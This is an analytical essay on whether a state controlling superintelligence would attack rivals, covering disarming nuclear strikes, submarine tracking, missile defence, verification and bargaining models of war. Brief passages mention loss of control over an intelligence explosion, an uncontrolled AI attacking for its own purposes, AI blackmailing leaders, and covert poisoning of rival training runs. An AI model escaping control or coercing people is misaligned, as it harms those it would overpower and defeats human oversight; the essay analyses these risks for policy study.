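# Would a State Able to Build Superintelligence Use It Offensively?

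## What would count as using superintelligence offensively?

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every domain. Nobody has built it, but companies in the United States and China are trying to, and strategists have begun to ask what the first state to control it would do to the others. It is an old worry that a state with a sudden, large lead in weapons might attack its rivals before they catch up. Whether a state with superintelligence would do so depends on the technology, international politics and the people in charge. The answer also depends on what counts as "offensive" use, which could range from sabotaging a rival's software to occupying its capital.

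### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must equal the most competent humans. Superintelligence is far more capable than AGI under either definition. AGI matters here mainly as a step towards superintelligence, because its owner could use a system with the skills of a good AI researcher to do AI research.

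An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that could start once AI systems do the work of improving AI. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. As a rough illustration, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang suppose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that someone develops an AI able to do world-class research at 100 times human pace, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if all that labour sped up the field only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

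The speed of AI progress affects how far the leader pulls ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that even a small lead becomes impossible to close once AI does the research. The blogger pimpale is more doubtful in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, arguing that today's language models take a long time to train, so the climb from human level to strong superintelligence would probably take months or years, and several projects might make it at the same time.

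In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals together if it chose to. This definition separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. pimpale prefers to combine the two, and counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has the "plausible political will" to exercise it, arguing that a weapon its owner would never fire, even in retaliation, gives no power. That is reasonable for someone listing dangerous weapons, but Bostrom's separation is better here because we can't investigate whether a state would attack if the definition already assumes it is willing to.

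A state can also do great harm with less than a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn deterrence and leave rivals at its mercy. The difference is whether rivals keep a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an attacker cannot easily find them. Strategists disagree about whether superintelligence could eliminate this capability.

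### Where AI stands in late 2026

No system available in late 2026 is superintelligent, and only a few writers hold that AGI has arrived. Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. Its original 2025 study found that the length of task the best models could complete doubled about every seven months, according to Amadori and colleagues, and later readings put the doubling time nearer four months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's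 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also had inside access to the AI company Anthropic for a separate investigation, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and credited most of the gain to AI. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Results from ordinary work are weaker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,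 cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. AI probably speeds up AI research by now, but mostly as an assistant to people, which is well short of an intelligence explosion.

Companies hold the leading systems. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Alibaba, all released within ten days of one another. Parekh's *AI* (2026) puts the value of Anthropic and OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars each. These firms also choose who gets the versions most useful to an attacker. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology than its twin Fable 5.2, only to customers it has vetted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that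 OpenAI does the same with GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Governments have varying influence over these companies. The Defense Production Act allows an American president to direct industry for national defence, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Without such a programme, a state that wanted to attack with superintelligence would have to buy it from a company, order the company to hand it over, or seize it.

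### From sabotage to conquest

Offensive use means using a capability to attack, disable, subvert or coerce another state, rather than to repel or deter its attack. The mildest form is covert sabotage of a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how bribed or blackmailed insiders could tamper with the training data, or hackers could quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may blame a bug. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel.

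A cyberattack on infrastructure affects people far outside the laboratory. In December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine linked to Russia cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state might use AI to build a cyberweapon that destroys a whole country's critical systems at once.

Political subversion targets a government and leaves infrastructure such as the power grid intact. In 1948 the CIA secretly funded Italy's Christian Democrats to keep the Communists from winning an election. The supply of money and agents limited such operations, and advanced AI would loosen that limit. Rendall and colleagues warn that AGI could make deception and propaganda possible on a broad scale.

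Coercion means making another state give something up by threatening to harm it, and may involve no damage. A state able to black out a rival's cities could demand that the rival close its AI data centres, and might get its way without an attack. Amadori and colleagues note that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could stop every other AI programme by threat alone. Some proposals are borderline. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they quote, wants the United States to wait until it is clearly going to win the AI race and then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on the technology. Whether this offer would be coercive depends on what would happen to China if it refused.

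To threaten a rival, a state also needs a weapon it can reveal. pimpale separates public capabilities, such as nuclear arms, from covert ones, which stop working once the other side knows about them. Knowledge of a secret flaw in a rival's software is covert, because the rival would repair the flaw on hearing the threat. A state can use such a weapon but cannot bargain with it. If superintelligence mostly produces weapons of this sort, coercion becomes harder and attacks more likely.

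The smallest use of open force is a limited operation against a weaker state, such as China's seizure of the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in a two-day battle in January 1974. A disarming strike is much larger, because it must destroy or disable a rival's second-strike capability before the rival can respond. An attacker would need, for example, to track every missile submarine at sea and every mobile launcher on land, and hit them at almost the same time. The most violent form is conquest, as when Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out seven months later. A conqueror with a decisive strategic advantage would not need to fear such a coalition, because by definition it could defeat all its rivals combined.

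States have done nearly all of these acts, or something close to them, with ordinary tools. The exception is the disarming strike, since no state has ever tried to destroy a rival's whole nuclear force. The likelihood of offensive use depends on which act is meant. Someone could sensibly think sabotage almost certain and conquest very unlikely. Two people who disagree about whether a state "would attack" may have different acts in mind.

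If an uncontrolled AI launched an attack for its own purposes, that would not count as a state using superintelligence offensively, because the state would not have decided to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who launched an all-out intelligence explosion would most likely lose control of it, and Rendall and colleagues treat this as the gravest danger of a race. The risk of losing control still affects whether a state would choose to attack, because a government unsure that it can control a system has a reason not to use it against anyone.

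### Prevention, pre-emption and defence

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack is launched because the attacker believes the rival is about to strike. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to use one, so the raid was preventive. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was going to attack. Writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably, as pimpale does when describing American plans against the Soviet Union. The difference matters in practice because many lawyers accept an imminent attack as grounds for self-defence, and far fewer accept a future shift in power.

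An intelligence explosion would blur the distinction between stopping a rival from growing stronger and pre-empting an imminent attack. When a rival is merely growing stronger, there are normally years for diplomacy. But if it could go from rough equality to dominance within months, a government might feel that waiting for signs of an attack meant waiting too long. Those signs would also be harder to read than troops massing on a border, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one training a harmless model. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks innocent. They think war would be more likely if one side could plainly see that the other's AI was in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

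Shutting down a rival's AI project can be an attack and still be presented as defence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The responses they envisage escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to missile strikes on data centres. They present this as deterrence that protects each state's survival, but a country whose data centre was hit would see a peacetime attack on its territory over software that had harmed nobody. The same ambiguity applies to the "pivotal act", the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for using a well-behaved AI to halt every competing project before one of them causes a disaster. Whoever carried it out might mean well by everyone, including the states whose projects were halted.

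Motive is therefore a poor test, since nearly every attacker can claim to be afraid. A better test is what the target is doing. Stopping an attack is defence, but if the target is only building something, disabling the project or blackmailing the target into giving it up is offensive use, even when done out of fear. The fear may excuse the act or make it more likely, but it doesn't make the act defensive. Some equipment is still hard to classify. A missile shield destroys only incoming weapons, yet a state that trusted its shield completely could attack others without fearing retaliation.

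### Could, would want to, would go through with it

People arguing about superintelligence and war often treat three questions as one: whether an attack could work, whether the state would want it, and whether the people who decide would go through with it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison illustrates the state's power but doesn't explain why it would want to conquer anybody when it might already be getting what it wanted through trade or pressure. In their case for MAIM, they similarly infer action from motive, concluding that states *will* act to disable a rival's superintelligence because it would threaten their survival. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this reasoning could fail. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop the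 project, and bombing it may risk nuclear war.

A state can also be able to build a weapon it has no desire to use. pimpale imagines a biological weapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune. A democracy might be able to make it but would have no use for it, while a terrorist group might find it acceptable.

The questions affect one another, mostly through what people believe. Leaders act on their own estimate of whether an attack would work, and that estimate can be wrong. Rendall and colleagues point out that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. An attack also depends on more than one person. A president or party leader has to order it, and officers have to carry it out. Because the leading systems are in private hands, a company's managers and engineers may have to cooperate as well. Any of these people can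 refuse for reasons unrelated to the national interest, such as conscience or fear of prosecution.

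## Could superintelligence make an attack on a nuclear-armed rival succeed?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that superintelligence would let one great power overrun another. A country that can still destroy a few of the invader's cities is dangerous to invade even after its army has lost. An attacker would first have to eliminate the rival's second-strike capability and be sure it had done so.

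### The case that it could

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He pictures superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. His example of a decisive technical lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or possibly only months, could create the same mismatch.

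Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy doesn't show whether an attack on a nuclear-armed rival would succeed. For that case, Aschenbrenner lists several possibilities. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the missile launchers that move by road. Millions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and superhuman hackers would shut down whole militaries. He gives each idea a sentence or two and doesn't work out how completely they would neutralize the rival's nuclear forces.

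Hendrycks and colleagues more carefully distinguish two levels of advantage. The first, subnuclear dominance, leaves the rival's nuclear deterrent intact. They place cyberweapons, next-generation drones and exotic electromagnetic pulse devices at this level. The second, a strategic monopoly, would require more, such as a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, or a shield that stops a retaliatory strike. The two levels need different evidence, because showing that AI can black out a country doesn't establish that it can find a submarine.

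The political scientist James Fearon disagrees with Aschenbrenner in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that the leading state would need either a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, and he expects superintelligence to provide neither. Their arguments are best compared one weapon at a time.

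### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the problem of finding them in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint clues from sonar, distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar images of the wakes they leave on the surface.

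Govind Pimpale, the blogger pimpale of the previous section, has the most concrete plan for finding and tracking submarines. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a dense constellation of radar satellites to spot wakes, and a second constellation that would sweep the sea with lasers. The lasers would detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Because satellites would catch only glimpses, underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once it was found.

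A state trying to protect its submarines has cheap countermeasures. Winter-Levy mentions jamming, and decoys that play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines can also stay near home, where their own navies can clear away foreign sensors. Pack ice hides submarines from lasers and their wakes from radar. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Winter-Levy also cites a study by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, but that period could be much shorter if an intelligence explosion fits 20 years of progress into two.

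Road-mobile launchers are large trucks carrying nuclear missiles, which Russia and China drive between hiding places. AI is well suited to finding them, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and a program could learn what a launcher looks like from the many available parade photographs. AI doesn't need to find a launcher's exact location, because in most public models of such an attack, the attacker narrows down the area and then bombards all of it with nuclear warheads. The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, drive faster or, in a crisis, shoot down the satellites, none of which requires advanced AI. Of all the parts of a second-strike capability, mobile launchers look the most exposed to a rival with much better AI, though a state that lost some of its launchers would still have its submarines.

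Silos don't move, so their positions are known, but an attacker would have to hit them quickly. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a government that launches on warning would fire its silo missiles before the attack landed. Pimpale points out that missiles fired from submarines on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would leave very little time to decide how to respond.

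### Missile defence

A missile shield would let an attacker miss some of its rival's weapons in a first strike, since it could shoot them down when the rival retaliated. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted about 99% of some 300 incoming weapons. Those weapons carried conventional explosives. If a shield stopped 99% of 300 nuclear warheads, three would still go off.

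Defending a continent is also much harder than defending a small country. Lalwani describes the task as tracking perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, working out which are real warheads, and hitting them all within half an hour. Decoys cost far less than interceptors. Better software would predict flight paths and pick out decoys more reliably, but it would need data from the rival's missile tests, and the rival can stage misleading tests.

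Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon notes that Russia, worried about American missile defence, is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans by itself. He also suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, and hide them there. Superintelligence might catch the smugglers, but the attacker could hardly be certain that it had caught them all. Fearon cites the precedent of Ukraine's 2025 strikes on Russian airfields, which used attack drones smuggled deep into Russia. That operation also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because the aircraft hit included bombers built to carry nuclear weapons.

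### Command systems

A country cannot use its missiles if nobody can order their launch, so most scenarios of easy victory rely on a cyberattack against the networks that carry launch orders. Of the possible methods, cyberattack depends least on factories and is the one at which current AI is strongest. Winter-Levy calls it the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess from outside, because everything about these networks is secret.

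Fearon's answer is stricter air-gapping, which means keeping a system physically disconnected from outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and says an AGI would have no reliable way around an air gap. That is true, although air gaps do sometimes fail. Stuxnet reached an Iranian plant that was cut off from the internet, probably on a memory stick. But someone attacking a nuclear command system would need a reliable method, because they couldn't wait and try again as Stuxnet's builders could.

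Killing a country's leaders or cutting off their communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, by Lalwani's count, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Fearon adds that the effects of a cyberattack on communications would wear off, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before then.

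### Weapons nobody has thought of

Aschenbrenner allows for inventions that no one can now foresee, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. Fearon complains that this turns the debate into Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. If superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, there is no point in discussing defences, and no government could be trusted with it either.

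He suggests some limits instead. Superintelligence couldn't break the laws of physics, predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in a closed room, or forecast events that depend on a vast number of unrecorded details. The military scholar Edward Geist, whom Fearon cites, goes further and claims that no computer could in practice combine all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, and his caution seems right. Proofs that a problem is too hard to compute usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with very good approximations.

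Fearon admits he doesn't know what could be done if an AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and missile crews. He considers this fanciful but offers little argument for that view.

pimpale gives a reason to expect fewer surprises. An early superintelligence would probably reach the easier technologies first, and those are mostly ones that engineers already discuss. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, three decades before anyone built one. This supports looking hard at satellites, drones and interceptors. It is weaker protection against a superintelligence that has been at work for several years.

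### From a design to an arsenal

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly superintelligence could produce military hardware. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, suppliers, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever country reorganises its arms industry best, which depends on politics as much as on AI. Weisiger adds that a new military AI would probably have blind spots, as present systems do, and that a determined enemy would look for them.

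Pimpale accepts that hardware is the obstacle but argues that AI would remove it by making hardware cheap. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender has the advantage. The weaker state could build more silos and submarines, but each would cost it more than the leader would spend to counter it. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the leader's costs tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

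Pimpale's own figures make the tenfold cut look optimistic. At the two rocket companies he uses, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and office work make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production spending would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale replies that the prices of purchased parts also include a lot of desk work. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. That is a fair point, but he blames much of the price on small production runs, and anyone ordering tens of thousands of interceptors would avoid that problem even without AI. A large cost advantage is plausible, but a tenfold one would require either robots that make production cheaper or good luck.

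*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear arsenals only give a weaker state time to build better protection, and that a state without comparable AI would run out of time. Winter-Levy frames the question as a race between the leader's progress and the rival's adaptation. The Soviet Union was losing a similar race from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy could track Soviet submarines better than most people realise, although never well enough for a disarming strike.

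Launching thousands of new satellites and interceptors would take years, and the rival would see it happening. Software that extracts more from intelligence already collected could be deployed overnight without anyone noticing. The most dangerous period would therefore be one in which better analysis and hacking alone were enough for a successful attack. On present evidence, they would probably expose many mobile launchers but would be much less likely to expose every submarine.

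### Three hundred targets

Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear targets, counting silos, trucks, submarines and bombers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If each result is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and on average three targets survive. At 99.9% each, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 74%. For a 90% chance, the attacker's failure rate could be no higher than about one in 2,850 per target.

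A shield would lower the success rate a strike needs. If each surviving target fires one warhead and the shield stops nine out of ten, a strike that destroys 99% of targets lets through no more warheads than a 99.9% strike without a shield. That assumption fails if even one submarine survives. Winter-Levy says a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and about 20 of them would get through the same shield.

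In a real attack, the chances of destroying each target would not be independent. A cyberattack might, for example, have an 80% chance of disabling the rival's command system everywhere at once, for long enough to hunt down every weapon. The chance of complete success would then be about 81%, even if the attacker had only a 99% chance against each target when the cyberattack failed. This makes command systems a tempting target. But the plan then depends on the cyberattack, and if that fails, the rival knows it is under attack and still has a working chain of command.

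Shared causes can also work against the attacker. Suppose the 99.9% figure depends on a single tracking program, and there is a 10% chance that the rival has found a decoy that fools it. The chance of destroying every weapon drops from 74% to about 67%. The scale of a failure changes more, because a fooled program might miss dozens of weapons, while random errors would miss one or two.

The chance of success also depends on how much damage the attacker's leaders would accept, a political judgment that better AI wouldn't settle. With a 99% chance of destroying each target, the attacker has only a 5% chance of destroying them all but about a 92% chance of leaving no more than five. Winter-Levy says most academic specialists think a few surviving weapons are enough to make the attack senseless. American policy has long leaned towards "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very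 different from losing 20 and that forces able to make that difference are worth having. A leader who thought this way in a desperate crisis might attack with capabilities that Fearon would call hopelessly inadequate.

### Knowing that it would work

An attacker has to decide whether to strike before it can find out if its estimate of success is right. Suppose its advisers can't tell whether their chance against each target is 99% or 99.9%, and think the two equally likely. They should then put the chance of succeeding against every target at about 40%, even if the true figure for each is 99.9%. A cautious leader would therefore value a real capability much less if nobody could verify it.

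An attacker would find it very hard to verify beforehand that a strike on a rival's nuclear forces would work. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 fails, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A navy can practise following a rival's submarines in peacetime, but it can't practise sinking all of them in the same few minutes as other forces hit every missile truck and silo. Malware would also be hard to test, because planting it in the real command network risks discovery and might look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to test it on a copy of the network built from incomplete knowledge.

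Simulations could fill some of the gap, and superintelligence would presumably make better ones. Fearon objects that with no real cases to compare against, nobody could tell whether a better-looking forecast was more accurate or just wrong in a more sophisticated way. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100% certainty. He would have to trust a machine whose reasoning his advisers might be unable to follow, and risk losing several cities if it was wrong. A long record of correct answers to other secret questions might persuade him, but it would be little evidence that the system could recognize decoys designed for this occasion.

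Mistakes can go the other way too. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than its actual progress. An overconfident government could launch a strike that was bound to fail. The intended victim may also lose faith in its own forces. The retired general John Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate.

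### Subnuclear power and easier targets

If a disarming strike is out of reach, the leading state could still have subnuclear dominance, but this would help it less than it might expect against a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more. His example is North Korea, which the United States and South Korea have not been able to make give up its bombs, although together they have about 1,000 times its economic output, according to Winter-Levy. A state whose power grid and banks had just collapsed under an AI cyberattack would still have its missiles and would care a great deal about the outcome.

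The auction works differently when less is at stake. A nuclear power is unlikely to risk its cities over a disputed island or a stretch of border, so better targeting or hacking could decide who holds it. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. American forces with the same tools could do similar damage to a Chinese invasion fleet. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war overall, because attackers have to cross open ground or water where improved sensors can detect them.

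Countries without nuclear weapons are much easier targets. An attacker that destroys 95% of a non-nuclear army's tanks and aircraft has nearly won, and the surviving 5% can't destroy the attacker's capital. The attacker can also proceed in stages, learn from what goes wrong and try again. The Gulf War is a reasonable guide to such a war. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces, and the gap between an army with superintelligence and one without would be far wider than the gap between those two sides.

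Weisiger expects the gap to be smallest against advanced armies that adapt quickly. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to new drones with new jammers and nets, and they lose equipment so fast that resupply limits what intelligent machines can achieve. Some non-nuclear states also have a nuclear-armed ally. Attacking Japan or Poland would risk war with the United States, so it would partly share the difficulties of attacking a nuclear-armed state.

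An attacker that won the war would still have to govern the defeated country. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority in Afghanistan and Iraq and failed to install the governments it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI propaganda might make occupation harder, because people who suspect that every friendly message comes from a machine will trust none of them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give dictators robot police and near-perfect lie detection for use at home. If he is right, an occupying army could use them too, and the failures in Afghanistan and Iraq would be a poor guide to how a future occupation would go.

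## Why might the leading state attack when it could bargain?

Wars destroy things that both sides wanted to keep. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds this puzzling because two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end could agree on that result beforehand and avoid the damage. In his example, two players divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100, so fighting is worth $30 to each of them. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

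When one side is much more likely to win, the terms of a deal change, but both sides can still do better by bargaining than by fighting. Suppose two players are competing for $100, and fighting would cost each of them $20. If one has a 95% chance of winning, fighting is worth $75 to that player and minus $15 to the other, who would do better to hand over the whole $100. A state with superintelligence might be in the stronger player's position. It could then get nearly everything it wanted by asking, so its ability to win a war doesn't explain why it would start one.

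### Secrets and promises

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that each government knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff had better intelligence and knew how much the Japanese army had improved, and he put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia might have offered more if it had believed this. But Japan could hardly prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder.

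A state with superintelligence could face the same difficulty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, points out that satellites can show how big a rival's data centres are but not which algorithms run inside them. The difficulty is greatest if the leader's advantage is covert, such as secret access to the rival's military networks. The rival may then refuse a demand it would have accepted had it known the odds, and the leader may attack a limited target to prove its strength.

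The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because nobody can trust one side to keep it once that side is stronger. If the leader's advantage is temporary, its rival would gladly promise to be as accommodating in ten years as it is today, since the alternative is a war it would probably lose. But once the rival has caught up, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and nobody can force it to. The leader can foresee this, so it may choose to fight while it would still win rather than accept today's concessions and watch its bargaining position decline.

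Fearon stresses that the leading state may have reason to attack just because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects the rival to attack it. His example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had dominated the region's oil, it could have driven much harder bargains.

According to *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the model's simplest case, with patient governments and a war that would destroy 20% of what they are dividing, the declining state fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to make it fight. Slow decline is less dangerous because the rising state can make up for each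 year's small loss with a small concession. An intelligence explosion is close to the worst case because it could shift power a long way very quickly.

A large advantage to striking first gives a state another reason to attack rather than bargain. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this advantage alone starts many wars, because the European powers that fought in 1914 had already lived in peace for years with the same weapons. This is less reassuring for superintelligence, because its weapons would be new.

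### When attacking pays

A simplified version of these models shows what the leader's choice depends on. Suppose the rival is so anxious to avoid war that it concedes everything in dispute for as long as the leader is ahead. The leader still does better by attacking now if

p − c > (1 − d) + d·v

The left side is the value of attacking, where p is the leader's chance of winning and c is the leader's losses from the war. The right side is the value of peace, in which the leader gets everything until its lead ends and a share v afterward. The leader gives weight 1 − d to the time before its lead ends and d to the time after. Both sides are measured as fractions of what is at stake, and the model assumes that a winner keeps everything permanently.

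Suppose one attack in 20 fails (p = 0.95). Suppose also that only a tenth of what the leader cares about falls within its lead (d = 0.9), which is about right for a government that expects to stay ahead for two years and discounts each later year by 5%. Finally, suppose the rival catches up completely and the two states then split everything evenly (v = 0.5). Peace is worth 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 to the leader, so it attacks if the harm it would suffer from war is less than 0.40, or 40% of everything in dispute. If v is instead 0.8, perhaps because the leader would have more chips and factories even after the rival had equally good AI, peace is worth 0.82 and the leader attacks only if that harm is less than 0.13.

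In this model, c is the cost of war relative to the value of the prize, as Fearon notes of costs in his own model. So two states with little to gain from beating each other have a high c even if a war would do little damage, while c is low for a government that believes the whole future is at stake, even if the war would be terrible.

In the next table, p stays at 0.95 and the discount at 5% a year, while the length of the lead varies. Each figure is the cost below which an attack is worthwhile.

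| The lead lasts | Rival catches up fully (v = 0.5) | Leader keeps most of its edge (v = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 2 years | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 10 years | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 30 years | 0.06 | never |

A state that expects to lose its lead has a reason to attack while it is still ahead, and a short lead makes attacking more tempting than a long one does. A state with a permanent lead has no such reason, and war would be pointless for it as long as its rival gave in. Yet people often cite lasting dominance as a reason to fear the first state with superintelligence. A state with a ten-year lead could collect concessions and reconsider in the ninth year, so the danger would be greatest when the lead was about to close. If the state couldn't tell when that would happen, it might strike early to be safe.

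Against a nuclear-armed rival, most of the cost of attacking comes from the chance of failure. Suppose a successful attack does the leader no harm, but one attack in 20 fails and brings nuclear retaliation. If the leader thinks retaliation would be eight times as bad as the prize is good, then c = 0.05 × 8 = 0.40, and attacking is not worthwhile even if the rival will catch up completely. With v = 0.8, retaliation only 2.6 times as bad is enough to deter the leader. At the same v, an attacker with an 81% chance of success should hold back even if c were zero, because peace would be worth more than an 81% chance at the prize.

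In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy similarly distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state would almost certainly get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, with which it would do so with almost no harm to itself. A state with only a decisive advantage might still lose trade, divert resources from a booming economy, or lose cities to a rival's few surviving warheads.

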